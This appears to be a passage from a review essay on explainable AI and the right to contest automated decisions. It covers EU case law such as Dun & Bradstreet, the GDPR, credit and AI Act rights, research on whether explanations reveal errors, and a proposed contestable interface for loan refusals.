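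In their demonstration, a man called Danny asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find his lost keys. The vehicle translates the request into unambiguous concepts and retrieves a plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires the object's identity, its appearance and the place where Danny last saw it. The vehicle has only the identity, so it asks Danny for the other two. Panels on the screen show how each robot has interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and how it reasons at each step. When the vehicle finds the keys, it gives their position to the drone by compass direction, but tells Danny that they are behind the couch.

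These panels show the actual process, so they avoid using a surrogate that misdescribes the model. If the vehicle asks an odd question, Danny can see which part of the plan prompted it. But the panels don't explain the learned parts, including how the robots move and search a space. If the drone flew over the keys without recognising them, Danny would want the learned part explained. It is hard to predict which components nobody will ask about.

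The proposal also brings back the main problem with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, because people have to write and maintain the knowledge. Language models could help draft it, as they do in Dejl and colleagues' system, but someone would still have to check the result. Nirenburg and colleagues go too far when they call generative AI permanently unexplainable, since Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations help predict the models' behaviour, though imperfectly.

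Nirenburg and colleagues suggest their panels as an alternative to benchmarks for judging systems, but they report no test with users. Danny might only want to know whether the robots had looked under the bed, but he would have several panels of concepts, agendas and reasoning to read.

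## Answering for a decision and contesting it

A loan applicant who can read every step of a bank's reasoning still needs a way to get a wrong decision changed. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defines it by the information people receive, which must give them enough basis to demand that a decision be revoked.

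Contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better result. Researchers have written far more about recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain that people seeking recourse accept the decision as correct, while people contesting it start from the possibility that it is wrong. If our applicant accepts that she is a bad risk, she can ask how much debt to pay off before applying again. If she thinks she would have repaid the loan, she needs evidence that the bank made a mistake.

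### The *Dun & Bradstreet* case

European courts have had to decide what a company must tell someone in this position. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight in calculating her score. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. The company provided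 nothing further after the ruling, and Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether this information was true. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

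Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 lets them ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, so scholars had disagreed about whether people had a right to one. The Court held that they do, because people can't properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

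According to the Court, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

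The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The right to check whether the data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves.

The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied people access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. As Górski recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), they allowed the maker of COMPAS, the tool that estimates the risk of re-arrest, to keep its method secret when the decision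 had a separate rationale.

A commentary on the European case, *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions. It objects that the Court ruled out the disclosure of detailed technical information and made the procedure for trade secrets burdensome. This is a serious problem because, although a short explanation is easier for CK to understand, the expert's longer list would have helped her find out whether the explanation was true. The company had already sent her information that seemed to contradict the refusal. An authority could check the company's account for her, but only if it takes up the case.

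### Which rights apply in December 2026

Suppose our applicant and her bank are in the EU. Her GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank might argue that a loan officer made the decision, and a credit agency might argue that it only supplied a number. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

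Two newer laws contain similar rights:

| Law | When it covers a decision | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the logic and consequences, human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effects, and a human review |
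| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR rights already apply. The credit directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Because it is a directive, our applicant would normally rely on her own country's version of it. The directive is easier to use than the GDPR because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment, so the bank can't avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal.

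People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 under the AI Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so a delay to those rules could delay this right too.

The delay would probably matter more to someone refused a job than to our loan applicant. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that lending falls under the credit directive. That seems mostly right, but because of "to the extent", Article 86 may still apply where the directive gives people weaker rights.

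These rights are not universal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision.

### Explanation or justification

Researchers have tried to work out which explanation methods would satisfy these laws. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by comparing their properties with what the Act requires. But SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), by the same three and others, had already noted that the AI Act was getting much of the attention while other areas of law seemed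 underexplored.

Górski goes further and argues that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the customer gains nothing. In his earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of explanation methods, such as passages of text with the influential words marked, were unsure how to interpret it. They were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments.

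Courts have not always required companies to give information about the individual case. Górski describes a ruling in which an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors. Such weights can mislead, because income might have half the weight in the model as a whole even when an applicant was refused because of credit history. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought that people should receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

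Górski proposes justification as an alternative. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons they can give to defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by saying that the score was 0.1.

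The bank might justify its decision to our applicant by saying that it doesn't lend to people whose debts exceed half their income, that she owes £20,000 and earns £30,000, and that the limit helps prevent people from borrowing more than they can repay. She could then dispute the debt figure or argue that the limit is unreasonable. She would have much less to dispute if the bank gave her only a SHAP value of −0.25 for debt.

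The weakness of this proposal is that the justification may have little to do with why the model rejected her application. If the model gave a lot of weight to her postcode, the bank could still cite a respectable policy that her application happened to breach. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to reduce their mistakes, but that might make it even easier to produce plausible reasons after the fact. A convenient justification would not meet the Court of Justice's requirement that companies explain the principles they "actually applied".

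Górski could reply that judges' stated reasons don't always match their real motives either. But an appeal court can overturn a judgment if its stated reasons are bad. The comparison works only if the bank's justification is similarly binding, so that the bank has to reconsider the refusal when our applicant shows the justification is wrong. Even then, an auditor would need access to the model to find out whether it used postcodes.

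### Why explanations rarely show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether popular explanation methods could at least help someone prove that a decision was a mistake. They start from the bank's own standard. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. The correct decision is to lend if

p(x) > τ

where x stands for the applicant's true details and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those details repays. The bank knows neither for certain, so it lends if

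p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the details in its records and p̂ is its model's estimate. The two decisions can differ because the model is wrong or because the records are.

A person might notice a mistake when an explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, the bank might refuse another applicant, who earns £29,900, and a counterfactual might show that it would have approved her at £30,000. It seems absurd that £100 should make the difference. If applicants this similar should get the same decision, the bank's decision is wrong for at least one of the two incomes. But it may be wrong at £30,000, in which case the refusal was correct.

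LIME supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose it shows that a higher income lowers the score for people like her. If higher incomes never make people less likely to repay, and LIME's linear model fits closely enough, the bank's model must give the wrong probability for someone with similar details. Her own score might still be right. Even if it is wrong, the decision could be correct. For example, if her score is 0.1 and should have been 0.3, both are below a threshold of 0.5.

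Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchor rules. They add in a footnote that even a version of Shapley values designed for counterfactual comparisons can't reliably reveal a nearby error, because it depends heavily on predictions for people with very different details. In each case, they assume that the person's common-sense expectation is correct, but often it isn't. For example, two nearly identical applicants may deserve different decisions if one is 17 and the other is 18.

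These methods can show that a model makes mistakes on cases similar to a person's, but most models do. Such mistakes could be a good reason to investigate the decision, but they aren't enough to overturn it.

The result covers only mistakes by the bank's own standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Wachter and colleagues found that a predicted grade depended on race, and evidence like this could support a discrimination complaint even if the original prediction was accurate. Explanations may therefore be more useful for challenging what a model takes into account than for showing that it got someone's case wrong.

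### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could do more.

The strongest ground for contesting a decision is an error in the person's data. The bank has recorded our applicant's debt as £20,000, but suppose she can prove that she now owes £5,000. The bank runs its model again with the correct figure and gets a score of 0.6, above its threshold of 0.5. To keep refusing her, the bank would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. She needs only to see the recorded figure and have the bank rerun the model with the correct one.

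Another kind is evidence that the model doesn't consider. Our applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the bank's form has no space for it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal model more evidence does not increase its mistakes on average. But the bank has no model that includes the new contract, so she has to persuade a person that the contract should change the decision. People who are good at arguing, or can pay someone to argue for them, will have an advantage.

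The third is disagreement between equally good models. Some of the choices a bank makes when it trains a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in these choices and are about equally accurate, but 60 would refuse our applicant and 40 would approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 40 are, so a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

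This is a weaker reason to reverse a refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the 40 models may be the ones that are wrong, in which case the bank was right to refuse her. But the 40% does show that her result depended partly on which model the bank happened to choose, so a person should review her case. If all 100 models would reject her application, the bank would have a better defence, although they could all share the same mistake.

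Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence. For example, the right to give one's point of view could include the right to submit new information. The judgment in CK's case supports part of this argument, since it recognises a right to check one's data and allows companies to explain how different data would have changed the result. With both, our applicant could find the old debt figure and learn whether correcting it could get her the loan. The Court did not require companies to train extra models or let people query the ones they have.

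### When explanations discourage appeals

An explanation can affect whether people challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Participants gave all their ratings on a seven-point scale.

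| Average rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that the explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That is a good reason to explain decisions politely, and people who accept a correct ruling avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal.

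But these figures don't show whether the explanations served accountability, because that depends on which appeals people gave up. Courts could spend more time on wrong rulings if explanations mostly put people off appealing against correct ones, but more wrong rulings would stand if explanations put everyone off equally. An organisation that wants fewer complaints would benefit either way. The ratings could also have risen without participants getting better at judging whether the ruling was sound.

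To test whether an explanation helps people decide when to appeal, researchers could give some participants a ruling with an error that a careful reader would notice, and others the same ruling without the error. A useful explanation would make people more likely to appeal against the flawed ruling and less likely to appeal against the other. Researchers should also study real disputes if possible, since people who imagine losing a case may react differently from people who have lost one.

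Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* that opaque systems used in courts can make it harder for people to contest important evidence and legal findings. An explanation that makes people trust such a system could make them less likely to complain without making the evidence or findings any easier to contest.

### Testing and certification instead of explanation

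Some researchers think organisations should put less effort into explaining black boxes and more into showing that they work. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), proposes that subject experts test an AI system's predictions against existing knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance. People could then rely on the system because it had consistently done well, even if they didn't understand how it worked.

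They support this with a study by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Explanations that adapted through interaction helped people most but were the least used. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation methods are useful for debugging and that interpretable models are a separate matter. They object to trying to win users' trust by explaining a black box afterwards.

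The argument is strong against that target. The experiments on reliance found that explanations often make people agree with an AI without helping them tell when it is right. A regulator who wants to know how many people a bank wrongly refuses will also learn more from tests than from reading many letters with SHAP values.

Even if tests show that the model is right about 95% of applicants, our applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. Testing the model also won't reveal that the bank has an old debt figure for her. The bank's records don't show how many refusals were wrong. To measure this, it could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

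Good records would help with individual cases. As Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. A bank may have bought the score from a credit agency, which may have bought its model from another company. If none of them keeps the data and the model version that produced the score, nobody can later reconstruct why our applicant got 0.1. The bank could require its suppliers to keep these records and hand them over after a complaint.

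Human review is also necessary, because someone has to be able to reverse the decision. But people can defer to a system they are supposed to check. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and the authorities relied on the computer's output. The reviewer should therefore judge the application before seeing the model's score, and should be someone other than the officer who refused the loan.

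Tests, records and reviewers would do more than most explanations to prevent and correct mistakes. But our applicant still needs reasons, because she may be the only person who knows that she has repaid her debt or signed a new contract. If the letter says only that a certified system refused her, she can't know that either fact is relevant. The Court of Justice has similarly held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

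### What a contestable interface would contain

The policy recommendations of Freiesleben and colleagues, together with the Court's requirements, suggest what a bank could show our applicant after a refusal:

| Part of the interface | What she could do with it |
|---|---|
| The data the bank used, with the date and source of each figure | Notice that her debt figure is a year old |
| The main reasons for the refusal, in plain words, with any specialised terms defined | See that debt was important and check that she has understood the reason |
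| A tool that runs the bank's model on corrected figures | Find out whether a debt of £5,000 would change the decision |
| The share of equally accurate models that would have approved her | See whether her refusal was a borderline case |
| A place to submit documents and other evidence | Add her loan statement and new employment contract |
| A named reviewer and a deadline | Get a decision from someone with the power to reverse the refusal |
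| A written reply, and the address of an outside body | Complain to an ombudsman if the reviewer has ignored her evidence |

The bank should save all of this with the model's original output, so that the ombudsman can see what the reviewer saw. Argumentation software could store each objection and reply. If the applicant's data came from a credit agency, the bank should send the agency the correction too, or the old figure may lead another bank to refuse her.

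The third row is likely to cause the most disagreement. With enough queries, a competitor could learn a lot about the bank's model, and a dishonest applicant could find out which false income to claim. The bank could limit queries and require proof before it changes a figure. If it still thought the tool would reveal a trade secret, having an authority run the test would be better than having no test. Training many models to fill the fourth row would be expensive, so a small lender might reasonably leave that row out and offer a human review to everyone it refuses.

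Freiesleben and colleagues justify their recommendations with arguments and proofs rather than tests on people. A bank could test an interface like this on old refusals, including some with known errors in the data. The best version would help people get as many wrongful refusals as possible reversed without also reversing many sound ones, and it might not be the version people found most reassuring.
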